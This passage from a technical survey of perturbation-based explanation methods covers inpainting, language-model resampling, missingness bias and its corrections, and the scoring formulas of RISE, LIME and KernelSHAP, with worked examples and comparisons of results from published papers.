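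The finished explanations did less consistently well. In one test, Chang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the region that FIDO highlighted and checked whether the crop was small but still recognisable to the classifier. The inpainter beat every other replacement on this measure. But when they compared the highlighted regions with boxes that people had drawn around the objects, the inpainter had the highest error rate of the six replacements, at 57.0%. Filling each gap with the average of nearby pixels gave 46.7%. They reply that a method which picks out only the essential pixels need not match a box around the whole object. This is fair, but it means the case for the inpainter depends on the other measures.

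Agarwal and Nguyen used the same inpainter and traced some of the problems to how FIDO uses it. FIDO keeps the object and uses the inpainter to generate a new background, a task it was not trained for. Given only a bird, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background. When Agarwal and Nguyen instead removed the bird and kept the background, the results looked natural.

They then put the inpainter into three existing methods. The error in locating objects fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for a sliding grey square, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.0% for a method that searches for a small mask to blur. The gains are consistent but small. The inpainter takes about 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics card, so a LIME explanation with 1,000 masks needs more than three minutes for inpainting alone.

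### Resampling words

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, apply the conditional average to text. Their method, OLM, hides a word, uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the sentence, and subtracts the classifier's average output on the new sentences from its original output. They argue against deletion using a hypothetical classifier that rates every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Suppose it correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting almost any word would make the sentence ungrammatical and sharply lower the positive score, so the attributions would reflect grammar rather than sentiment. Deleting words from a negative review would not change the output, so every word would look irrelevant.

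OLM and deletion gave quite different scores. The correlation between them was 0.60 for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and 0.25 for classifying whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is to be expected, since deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

One review in the comparison reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Only the two methods based on resampling gave "forced" a high score. The other words are still negative without it, but BERT's suggested replacements included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and each of these changed the classifier's prediction to positive. Part of the score for "forced" therefore comes from the positive words BERT added.

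Kim and colleagues developed nearly the same method at about the same time and called it *input marginalisation*. They measure the change in log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), instead of the change in probability. Words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalisation, compared with 0.175 when the padding token replaced them.

Computing this method's exact average takes 30,522 classifier runs for each word in the text, one for every token in BERT's vocabulary, whereas deleting the word takes one run. Keeping only candidates with a probability above 0.00001 reduced this to 791 runs per word with almost no change in the scores. A cutoff of 0.001 reduced it to 33 runs, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.993 with the exact ones.

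The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the replacements. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, without changing the classifier they were explaining, the score for "movie" in one example fell from 0.631 to 0.321, and the score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007.

### A two-word example

A hypothetical classifier estimates whether a text names a US city. It gives "San Francisco" a score of 0.9, "Francisco" alone 0.3 and "San" alone 0.5.

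To resample "San", the analyst uses a language model to predict the word before "Francisco". The model assigns probability 0.95 to "San" and 0.05 to "Don". The classifier outputs 0.9 for "San Francisco" and 0.1 for "Don Francisco", so the average output is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. To resample "Francisco", the analyst uses the language model to predict the word after "San". The candidates are "Francisco" (0.40), "Diego" (0.35) and "Salvador" (0.25), for which the classifier outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.70.

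| Hidden word | Score by deletion | Score by resampling |
|---|---|---|
| San | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.9 − 0.86 = 0.04 |
| Francisco | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.9 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

Deletion and resampling rank "San" and "Francisco" in opposite orders. Deletion ranks "San" higher because the classifier is less able to recognise the city without it. Under resampling, "San" has almost no importance, because it is easy to predict from "Francisco" and the language model puts it back.

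Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) show in *Double Trouble* that this happens with real classifiers. One of their examples pairs a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" with a contradictory one about people preparing cars. BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so input marginalisation gives the word a score near zero. The score stayed near zero all three times they replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers, so it does not measure how the classifier under study uses the word. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time across three datasets.

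Excluding the original word from the candidates would not help much. The remaining candidates to replace "hot" are so improbable that the sentence becomes unnatural again, which resampling was supposed to prevent.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that resampling single words works better than deleting them. In one test, they removed each method's top-scoring words from the training texts, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy, which should fall further if the removed words mattered more. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6% for deletion scores and 76.2% for resampling scores. With 20% or 30% removed, the difference was not statistically significant. Deleting one word lowers the classifiers' accuracy by only one to five percentage points, so resampling has little distortion to correct.

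LIME removes about half the words at once, which lowers accuracy by 16 to 26 points. For LIME, filling the gaps with BERT's top suggestions gave slightly but consistently better results in the retraining tests, but it did not bring the explanations closer to the words that people had highlighted. Deletion is therefore a sensible default for scores based on one missing word. Infilling is worth the extra computation mainly when each mask hides a large part of the text.

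### Credit for a unit the model never reads

The conditional average can also err in the other direction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. In the data the two are always equal, and both are 1 half the time. For an input where both are 1, the value functions are:

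| Kept features | Independent average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the independent average, the Shapley value is 1/2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. With the conditional average, each gets 1/4. The second feature reveals the first, so it gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. As in the "San Francisco" problem, leave-one-out on the conditional column gives zero to both features, including the only one the model uses.

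Janzing and colleagues conclude that the independent average is right in principle. They treat the inputs as causes of the program's output. An experimenter tests a cause by setting it by hand and leaving everything else as it would usually be, which breaks the correlations in the data. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the independent one as an approximation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation was better than the definition, and later attempts to estimate the conditional average more closely were a mistake.

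*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites the opposing argument that independent averages may give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. It also points out that in the real world a change in one feature may cause a change in another. Independent averages also rely on combinations of features that may never occur. In the two-feature model, they require evaluating inputs where the features differ, and the data contain no such inputs. This is harmless for a formula this simple, but a neural network's output on such an input may be close to arbitrary.

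Much of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Suppose a bank's model does not use an applicant's sex but uses a column that closely tracks it. The independent average gives sex a score of zero, which is correct if the question is which inputs the model uses. The conditional average gives sex a nonzero score, which is informative if the question is whether decisions differ between men and women. The first question is usually more relevant for debugging a model.

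### Diffusion models and large language models

Better generators make more convincing replacements, but they are also less constrained in what they add. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to test explanations from other methods. It repaints the highest-scoring patches and checks whether the classifier switches from its first choice of class to its second. This tests why the classifier chose one class over a specific alternative, which is a narrower question than what happens when the evidence disappears. The procedure repaints at most half the image because, beyond that, the generator often reaches the second class simply by adding another object.

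*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces LIME's deleted words with text from a large language model. An earlier method, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase the entire text, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the classifier. LIME-LLM requires the model to copy the kept words exactly and to write one new text for each mask, with 20 masks per explanation. For half of the masks, the model is instructed to fill the gaps so that the classifier's original label still fits. For the other half, it is instructed to choose words that push the text towards a different label. LIME's usual surrogate then turns the classifier's outputs into scores.

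Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with words that people had highlighted in 150 short texts. They measured the probability that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

Two of LIME's results are well below chance. Reversing its ranking of the ungrammatical sentences would give 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM's score. Perhaps LIME's scores had the wrong sign for this comparison, for example because they described evidence for the opposite class. Either way, the gap in the table is weak evidence that broken text caused LIME's poor results.

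A more basic problem is that the language model's assumptions about which words matter affect the explanation. The model is given the label each new text should support, and the masks meant to change the label favour words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. The resulting scores may agree with human highlights because people share those assumptions. A fairer test would use a classifier known to rely on an irrelevant word, like the one that used "Posting" to recognise atheists, and check whether LIME-LLM identifies that word.

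## Detecting and correcting distortion caused by the mask

Blacking out patches away from a tumour in a brain scan can change a classifier's prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a case like this with a vision transformer trained on brain scans. Leave-one-out or LIME could then give the blacked-out patches high scores for "tumour", although they contain no sign of one.

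*Missingness bias* is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the mask itself, not by the loss of information. The analyst needs to look at many images to tell whether a shift is systematic.

### Measuring the shift

The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masks. The analyst runs the model on a large set of inputs and counts the predictions, then masks the same inputs at random and counts again. If p_k is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class k, and q_k the share of masked inputs, the KL divergence is

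D = Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

It is zero if the shares are the same, and it grows as the masked predictions pile up in classes that were rarer before.

For example, a classifier might label half of the clean scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but split the masked scans 90/10. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.51.

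The KL divergence can miss a distortion because it compares only the total number of predictions in each class. If masking changes 20 predictions from tumour to healthy and 20 from healthy to tumour, the totals stay the same and the divergence is zero. A program that ignored the scan and drew a class at random in the clean proportions would also score close to zero.

It can also indicate a distortion where there is none. If a mask covers the whole tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, and the totals shift because information is missing. Sridhar and colleagues checked for this by leaving the central patches unmasked, where the tumour was most likely to be, and the predictions still shifted towards "healthy". It therefore helps to also measure accuracy at several masking rates and check which classes' totals rise.

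### Mazes and crossword puzzles

The term "missingness bias" comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Patches were painted black for a ResNet-50, while the corresponding tokens were dropped for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

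As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions moved towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, understandably, since a photograph covered in scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword. With a quarter of the image masked, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content. They also changed quickly when the least important patches were masked first. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class.

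Replacing black with the average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but hides less of the content. The bias was also smaller with very large patches.

Jain and colleagues changed both the network and the method of removing patches in their main comparison. When they blacked out pixels for both networks, the transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens instead reduced its bias further. So some of the advantage comes from the transformer itself.

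### What the bias does to LIME

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight mask colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the top-scoring patches. For the ResNet, the overlap was barely larger than for random maps, so masking with black and masking with yellow could highlight almost unrelated parts of the same photograph. The transformer's maps always agree because dropping tokens involves no choice of colour, but this doesn't show that they are correct.

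Jain and colleagues evaluated the maps with a *top-k test*, which removes the k highest-scoring patches and checks whether the prediction changes. They tried four maps on each network: its own LIME map, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, removing patches changed predictions at about the same rate whichever map was used. On the transformer, predictions changed fastest with its own map, followed by the map from its copy, and the other two maps had little effect.

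The ResNet's LIME maps may still have had some value. The test also blacks out patches, and if almost any set of black squares changes the prediction, even a perfect map would look no better than a random one. Either way, the analyst cannot tell a good map from a bad one.

### Masked text

Hase, Xie and Bansal make a related argument about text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). If an analyst fine-tunes BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then replaces each word with the mask token, every masked input is identical. The fine-tuning data never contained this input, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. Every attribution is measured against that output, so it depends partly on chance. Hase and colleagues call such explanations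 "socially misaligned", because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

They also measured which replacements disturb a classifier least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and recorded how much accuracy fell. Attention masking and the mask token did best, beating the next best option by up to 5.5 percentage points. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Resampling from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

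Accuracy may be an unfair test of resampling, because the new words can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a classifier that correctly classifies the new sentence is then marked wrong. The results are more useful for choosing among the simpler replacements, especially for methods like LIME that hide many words at once. They also support using the mask token, even for classifiers that weren't fine-tuned with it, possibly because the original training of BERT and RoBERTa included it.

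### Training on masked inputs

If masked inputs confuse a model because they are unfamiliar, an obvious remedy is to train it on such inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half the patches removed at random. The ResNet's predictions became much more stable under masking, and the top-k test could now distinguish the ResNet's own LIME map from the others. The transformer's behavior changed little. Training a ResNet-50 took them about 20 hours on four graphics cards.

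Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. In their tests of replacements, it reduced the accuracy lost to masking by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

Retraining also changed how important the words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. Removing those words lowered it by 55.8 points for the standard models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had exaggerated the effect in the standard models. The retrained models may also rely on more words at once, which would make any small group of words matter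 less.

A model trained on masked inputs can still use the shape of the mask. For example, a black patch in the shape of sunglasses can reveal the class "sunglasses". Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested for this by cutting object-shaped masks into quarters and moving each quarter to the opposite corner, which preserves the mask's area and colour but destroys its outline. They found that a ResNet-50 still relied on the outline for some classes even after training with grey patches. The problem is most relevant to object segments like SAM's, which closely trace the object they hide.

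### Keeping masked content out of the computation

An analyst with access to the network's internals can instead prevent it from processing the masked area. In a vision transformer, this means dropping the tokens for the masked patches, as Jain and colleagues did. If a superpixel covered only part of a patch, they dropped the whole patch, so they removed slightly more of the image than the superpixel covered.

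In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use token dropping to find predictions that rely on the background. They drop each of an image's 196 tokens in turn, then divide the largest fall in confidence from dropping a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from dropping one inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that something in the background matters more than the object. They argue that a shorter list of tokens is still a natural input for a transformer. This is probably true with one of 196 tokens missing, but less certain for LIME, which often hides half the image.

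For convolutional networks, the *layer masking* of Balasubramanian and Feizi approximates dropping patches without retraining. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so the network doesn't detect a false edge. After the convolution, a position counts as visible if any visible input contributed to it. The network's final average over the image includes only the visible positions.

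Balasubramanian and Feizi compared it with black and grey masks on a ResNet-50. The table gives the average accuracy as the share of removed patches rises from none to all:

| Masking | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most important ones first. Loss of information cannot explain this. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that the important patches usually lie together, whereas random ones form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, removing the important patches first did more damage, as it should.

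Layer masking also improved LIME. With the 20 top-scoring patches painted grey, the ResNet's accuracy was 0.609 when LIME had used grey masks and 0.334 when it had used layer masking. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the removed patches mattered more. The test also used grey, which if anything should have favoured the grey-mask explanations.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves the model alone and corrects only its outputs. It needs the *logits*, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. If f(x′) is the list of logits for a masked input x′, the corrected logits are

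R(x′) = W f(x′) + b

For m classes, W is an m-by-m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. To fit them, the analyst collects pairs of a clean input x and a masked version x′, and minimises

L(W, b) = average of −ln P(c | R(x′))

Here c is the class that the model predicts for the clean input, and P(c | R(x′)) is the probability of that class according to the corrected logits. The procedure uses the model's predictions on clean inputs as targets, so it doesn't need true labels. The brain scans have four classes, so there are only 20 numbers to fit. With 1,000 classes there are about a million, and overfitting becomes a risk. The objective is convex, so gradient descent won't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each fit in the paper's timing tests took five seconds or less.

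Suppose a model gives a masked scan a 70% probability of "healthy" and 30% of "tumour". The log-odds of "healthy" are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If masks of this size tend to raise the log-odds by 1.25, the correction subtracts that amount, leaving −0.40. This corresponds to 40% for "healthy" and 60% for "tumour".

Since the bias usually depends on how much of the input is hidden, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each masking rate. For scores computed on logits, b then adds the same amount to the output for every mask of the same size. This shifts all leave-one-out scores or Shapley values equally, so only W or the conversion to probabilities can change their ranking.

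Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for tables. "Built-in support" means attention masking for the transformer and Llama, and XGBoost's own handling of missing values. These are the KL divergences in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, where lower is better:

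| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
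| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

For comparison, a shift from 50/50 to 74/26 in a two-class problem gives about 0.12, and a shift to 56/44 gives about 0.007.

MCal leaves the least bias on seven datasets. On the brain scans, retraining left about a tenth as much bias as MCal. The comparison also favours MCal somewhat, because MCal uses a separate correction for each masking rate while the retrained model must handle every rate. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates typically does worse than retraining.

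Built-in support for missing values doubled the divergence on Breast Cancer and nearly tripled it on Cardiotocography. When a value is missing, XGBoost follows a branch it learned from gaps in its training data. If the training data had no gaps, the choice of branch is arbitrary, which may have happened here.

Attention masking barely helped on the chest X-rays and breast tissue, and it slightly worsened the results on the brain scans. Jain and colleagues got good results from dropping tokens, but they compared a transformer with a ResNet, whereas the uncorrected model here is already a transformer. Some of the shift may also be legitimate, because hiding a tumour removes the evidence for it.

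Some of the other figures need checking. According to the paper, the uncorrected models and the "replacement" baseline both fill gaps in tables with the column mean, yet their results on the same dataset differ by up to 0.042. *Temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one positive number, can't change which class has the highest score, so it shouldn't affect this measure. It made no difference on the three tables, but on MedMCQA the divergence rose from 0.189 to 0.781. These discrepancies don't affect the main result, since MCal's improvements are mostly much larger than 0.042 and appear on every dataset.

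The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the units that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and found that more of the original confidence remained after correction. But MCal is fitted to recover the clean prediction from a masked input, so it would probably raise this figure even for randomly chosen units. A better test would use the same model to compare the rankings made with and without MCal.

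### Is the corrected model still the model to be explained?

Hase and colleagues point out that when a mask lowers a single trained model's confidence, the cause is not in doubt, because the analyst replaced some content and the output changed. A model familiar with masked inputs would be a different model, trained on different data. An uncorrected score therefore correctly measures what happens when a black square covers part of the image, which is useful to know if dirt on a camera lens could have the same effect. The score is misleading when someone reads it as the value of the information under the square.

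Retraining changes the model most. Jain and colleagues warn that a retrained network is a surrogate, and that what explains its predictions may not explain the original's. This objection doesn't apply if people will use the retrained network itself. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend training on masked texts when a model is meant to be explained. An analyst auditing a system already in use doesn't have this option.

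Dropping tokens and layer masking keep the original weights, and with nothing masked the network gives its usual output. MCal keeps the weights too, but W can mix the classes, so that evidence for one type of tumour in the original outputs becomes evidence for another. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) warn that arbitrary changes to the outputs may distort the behaviour that the analyst wants to explain. Their own method, ReCalX, uses only temperature scaling, with a different temperature for each range of masking rates. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the classes for any input. Scans that the model wrongly labels "healthy" therefore keep that label, so ReCalX can't repair a shift from 50/50 to 90/10.

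Any correction that removes the bias may also change the model's behaviour. A practical approach is to drop tokens or block attention where the model allows it, then check whether the class frequencies still shift. If they do, the analyst can compute the attributions with and without a correction such as MCal. Units that rank high both times are safer to report than units that rank high only after the correction. Agreement between the two doesn't rule out deception, because people can build models that look harmless in explanations based on masked inputs.

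## Turning masked predictions into scores

Running the model on masked inputs gives one output for each mask. The scores depend on which masks the analyst chose and on the formula that combines the outputs.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window, such as the grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, is leave-one-out for images. The score at each position is the fall in the output:

score of window w = f(x) − f(x with w masked)

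Where windows overlap, a pixel can take the average score of the windows that cover it. A window k pixels wide, moved in steps of t pixels, has ((W − k)/t + 1)² positions on an image W pixels wide. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel window and a step of 8 on 224-pixel images, which takes 441 runs plus one for the original. A 10-pixel window with a step of 1 has 46,225 positions on an image of that size, which is why Zintgraf and colleagues needed so many runs.

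Each leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing a single feature, and the scores become less informative about larger removals. Ancona and colleagues drew random sets of pixels or words and compared the sum of each set's scores with the effect of removing the whole set. In all of their experiments, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew.

### Random masks with RISE

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, hides many areas at once. Each mask takes three steps:

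1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells.
3. Cut out an image-sized area at a random offset.

The analyst multiplies the image by the mask, which turns the hidden areas black, and runs the model. With N masks that keep each unit with probability p, the score is

score of unit i = (1 / pN) Σ f(x, zₙ) zₙᵢ

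where zₙᵢ is 1 if mask n keeps unit i and 0 if it doesn't. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a VGG-16 and 8,000 for a ResNet-50. They avoid switching single pixels on and off because small scattered changes can alter a prediction sharply, and because the number of possible masks would be far larger.

Each run returns a probability for every class, so the same masks give a heatmap for each class. In one photograph of several sheep, a ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

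The RISE score is the mean output over the masks that keep a unit, which is not yet the unit's effect. Call this mean m₁, and let m₀ be the mean over the masks that hide the unit. The mean over all masks is then m = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, which rearranges to

m₁ = m + (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Since m and p are the same for every unit, RISE ranks the units in exactly the same order as the difference m₁ − m₀. If the masks are independent, the other units appear equally often in both means, so the difference is the average effect of adding the unit. For the loan applicant, with p = 1/2 and m = 53.5, the numbers are:

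| Column | Mean when kept (RISE score) | Mean when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.5 | 45.5 | 16 |
| Savings | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 57 | −7 |

The difference of means restores the minus sign that the RISE score loses. Here it also equals the Shapley value, because the loan table has no interactions beyond pairs, but in general the two can differ. With p = 1/2, the difference of means weights every set of other units equally, while the Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight.

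The RISE formula also adds some avoidable noise because it divides by pN, the expected number of masks that keep the unit, while the actual number varies by chance. With 4,000 masks, the actual number typically varies by about 1.6%, and the score varies with it. Dividing by the actual number removes this source of noise.

### Weighted regression with LIME

LIME also starts from random masks, but it fits a linear surrogate to the outputs. It finds the intercept φ₀ and the scores φᵢ that minimise

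Σ π(zₙ) [v(zₙ) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ zₙᵢ]² + α Σ φᵢ²

The last term keeps the scores small. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes masks close to the original input count more. D is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, which is 1 − √(k/d) when the mask keeps k of d units. With σ = 0.25, a mask that keeps 90% of the units has weight 0.96, one that keeps half has 0.25, and one that keeps 10% has 0.0006. The analyst chooses σ, and changing it can change the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masks, the setting in its published code.

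If every mask had the same weight and α were zero, LIME's scores would approach m₁ − m₀ as the number of masks grew. The regression has the advantage of accounting for which other units each mask kept, whereas RISE treats their effects as noise.

This advantage disappears when there are few masks. In Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, RISE did much better than LIME and SHAP with only 50 random masks for about 49 units. This is probably because a regression with 49 scores and an intercept has 50 unknowns, so with 50 masks it can fit the noise almost perfectly.

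### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate too, but with weights that lead to Shapley values. A mask that keeps s of d units has the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. This fixes the intercept at v(no units) and makes the scores add up to v(all units) − v(no units). If the regression includes every mask, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

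With three loan columns, all six masks between empty and full have the same weight, 1/3. The surrogate starts at 40 and adds 16, 13 and −7:

| Kept columns | Model | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64 | 56 | 8 |
| Savings | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| Income, savings | 66 | 69 | −3 |
| Income, missed payments | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Savings, missed payments | 54 | 46 | 8 |

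No other scores that add up to 22 give a smaller sum of squared differences. The surrogate is still off by up to 8 points, so even exact Shapley values can predict individual masked outputs poorly.

For larger inputs, KernelSHAP samples masks at random in proportion to their weights. The probability of drawing a mask of size s is proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), which favours nearly empty and nearly full masks. With 196 patches, about 17% of the sampled masks keep only one patch or hide only one. LIME, by contrast, gives nearly empty masks almost no weight.

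### Sampling error and paired masks

Two runs of KernelSHAP with different random masks give different scores. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the calculation 250 times for one prediction about a person's income and found that almost all of the error was random variation rather than systematic bias. They also built a provably unbiased version, but its scores varied more, so they recommend the original.

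The variance of the unbiased version provably falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of masks, so halving the typical error takes four times as many masks. The analyst can estimate the variance while sampling and stop once the scores are precise enough.

Covert and Lee also propose *paired masks*, in which each sampled mask comes with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the units the first one hides. The loan example shows why this can help. For each pair, compare the difference between the two model outputs with the difference that the Shapley values predict:

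| Mask | Complement | Model | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Savings, missed payments | 64 − 54 = 10 | 16 − 13 + 7 = 10 |
| Savings | Income, missed payments | 58 − 54 = 4 | 13 − 16 + 7 = 4 |
| Missed payments | Income, savings | 30 − 66 = −36 | −7 − 16 − 13 = −36 |

The surrogate misses the single outputs by up to 8 points but predicts the differences exactly. Interactions between two columns cancel out in the differences, except for the half share that each column receives. The analyst can recover the exact Shapley values from two pairs plus the empty and full masks, which takes six runs instead of eight. If three or more units interact, some error remains.

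Covert and Lee prove that pairing each mask with its complement makes unbiased KernelSHAP more precise for value functions that meet a certain condition, even after counting two runs per pair. They found a similar gain for ordinary KernelSHAP in experiments. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) attributes the gain to a negative correlation between the two outputs in a pair. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps ordinary KernelSHAP with large samples and gives an example in which 256 samples produce very accurate estimates on average.

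Pairing doesn't always help, though. *Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which it reduces the error for a related family of estimators, and shows that it can increase the error when the condition fails.

### How many masks are enough

The number of model runs needed depends on how many units there are and how strongly they interact. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) measured it in *FastSHAP* on tables with 12, 60 and 96 columns. To reach a fixed level of accuracy, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs, or 250 to 1,000 with paired masks. Revealing the columns in random orders, as in the definition of the Shapley value, took 300 to 1,000 runs for the same accuracy, or 200 to 500 with paired orders.

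Images need many more masks. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that KernelSHAP took more than 100,000 masks to converge for vision transformers, which typically split an image into 196 patches.

The number of masks RISE needs depends mostly on how fine the grid is. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports that about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, while a fine one may take thousands or tens of thousands. Grids finer than 12 by 12 gave noisy heatmaps with fewer than 10,000 masks. Sakowicz also warns that masks that hide everything or nothing give no information about where the evidence lies. On a 7-by-7 grid, such masks almost never occur when each cell has a 1/2 chance of staying visible, but when the chance is only 1/49, about 36% of masks hide everything.

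| Method | Score of a unit | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Fall in output without the unit | d + 1 |
| Sliding window | Average fall over the windows that cover it | Number of positions + 1, such as 442 |
| RISE | Mean output over the masks that keep it | N, such as 4,000 or 8,000 |
| LIME | Regression weight, with more weight on nearly full masks | N, such as 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | Regression weight, with Shapley weights | N + 2, from hundreds to over 100,000 |

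A simple check is to repeat the whole calculation with new random masks. If the top units change, there were too few.

### Explainers trained to predict the scores

An analyst who has thousands of inputs to explain can train a second network, an *explainer*, to output all the scores in one pass. The obvious way to train one would be on inputs with known Shapley values, but those are too expensive to compute. Jethani and colleagues avoid the problem in FastSHAP by using KernelSHAP's own regression error as the training loss:

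loss = average of [v(z) − v(no units) − Σ φᵢ(x) zᵢ]²

The average covers inputs, classes and masks drawn with the Shapley weights, and φᵢ(x) is the explainer's score for unit i of input x. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all inputs. If the scores satisfy completeness, the loss is lowest when they are the exact Shapley values, so training needs only the model's outputs on masked inputs. To enforce completeness, the analyst can spread any shortfall in the scores' total equally over the units.

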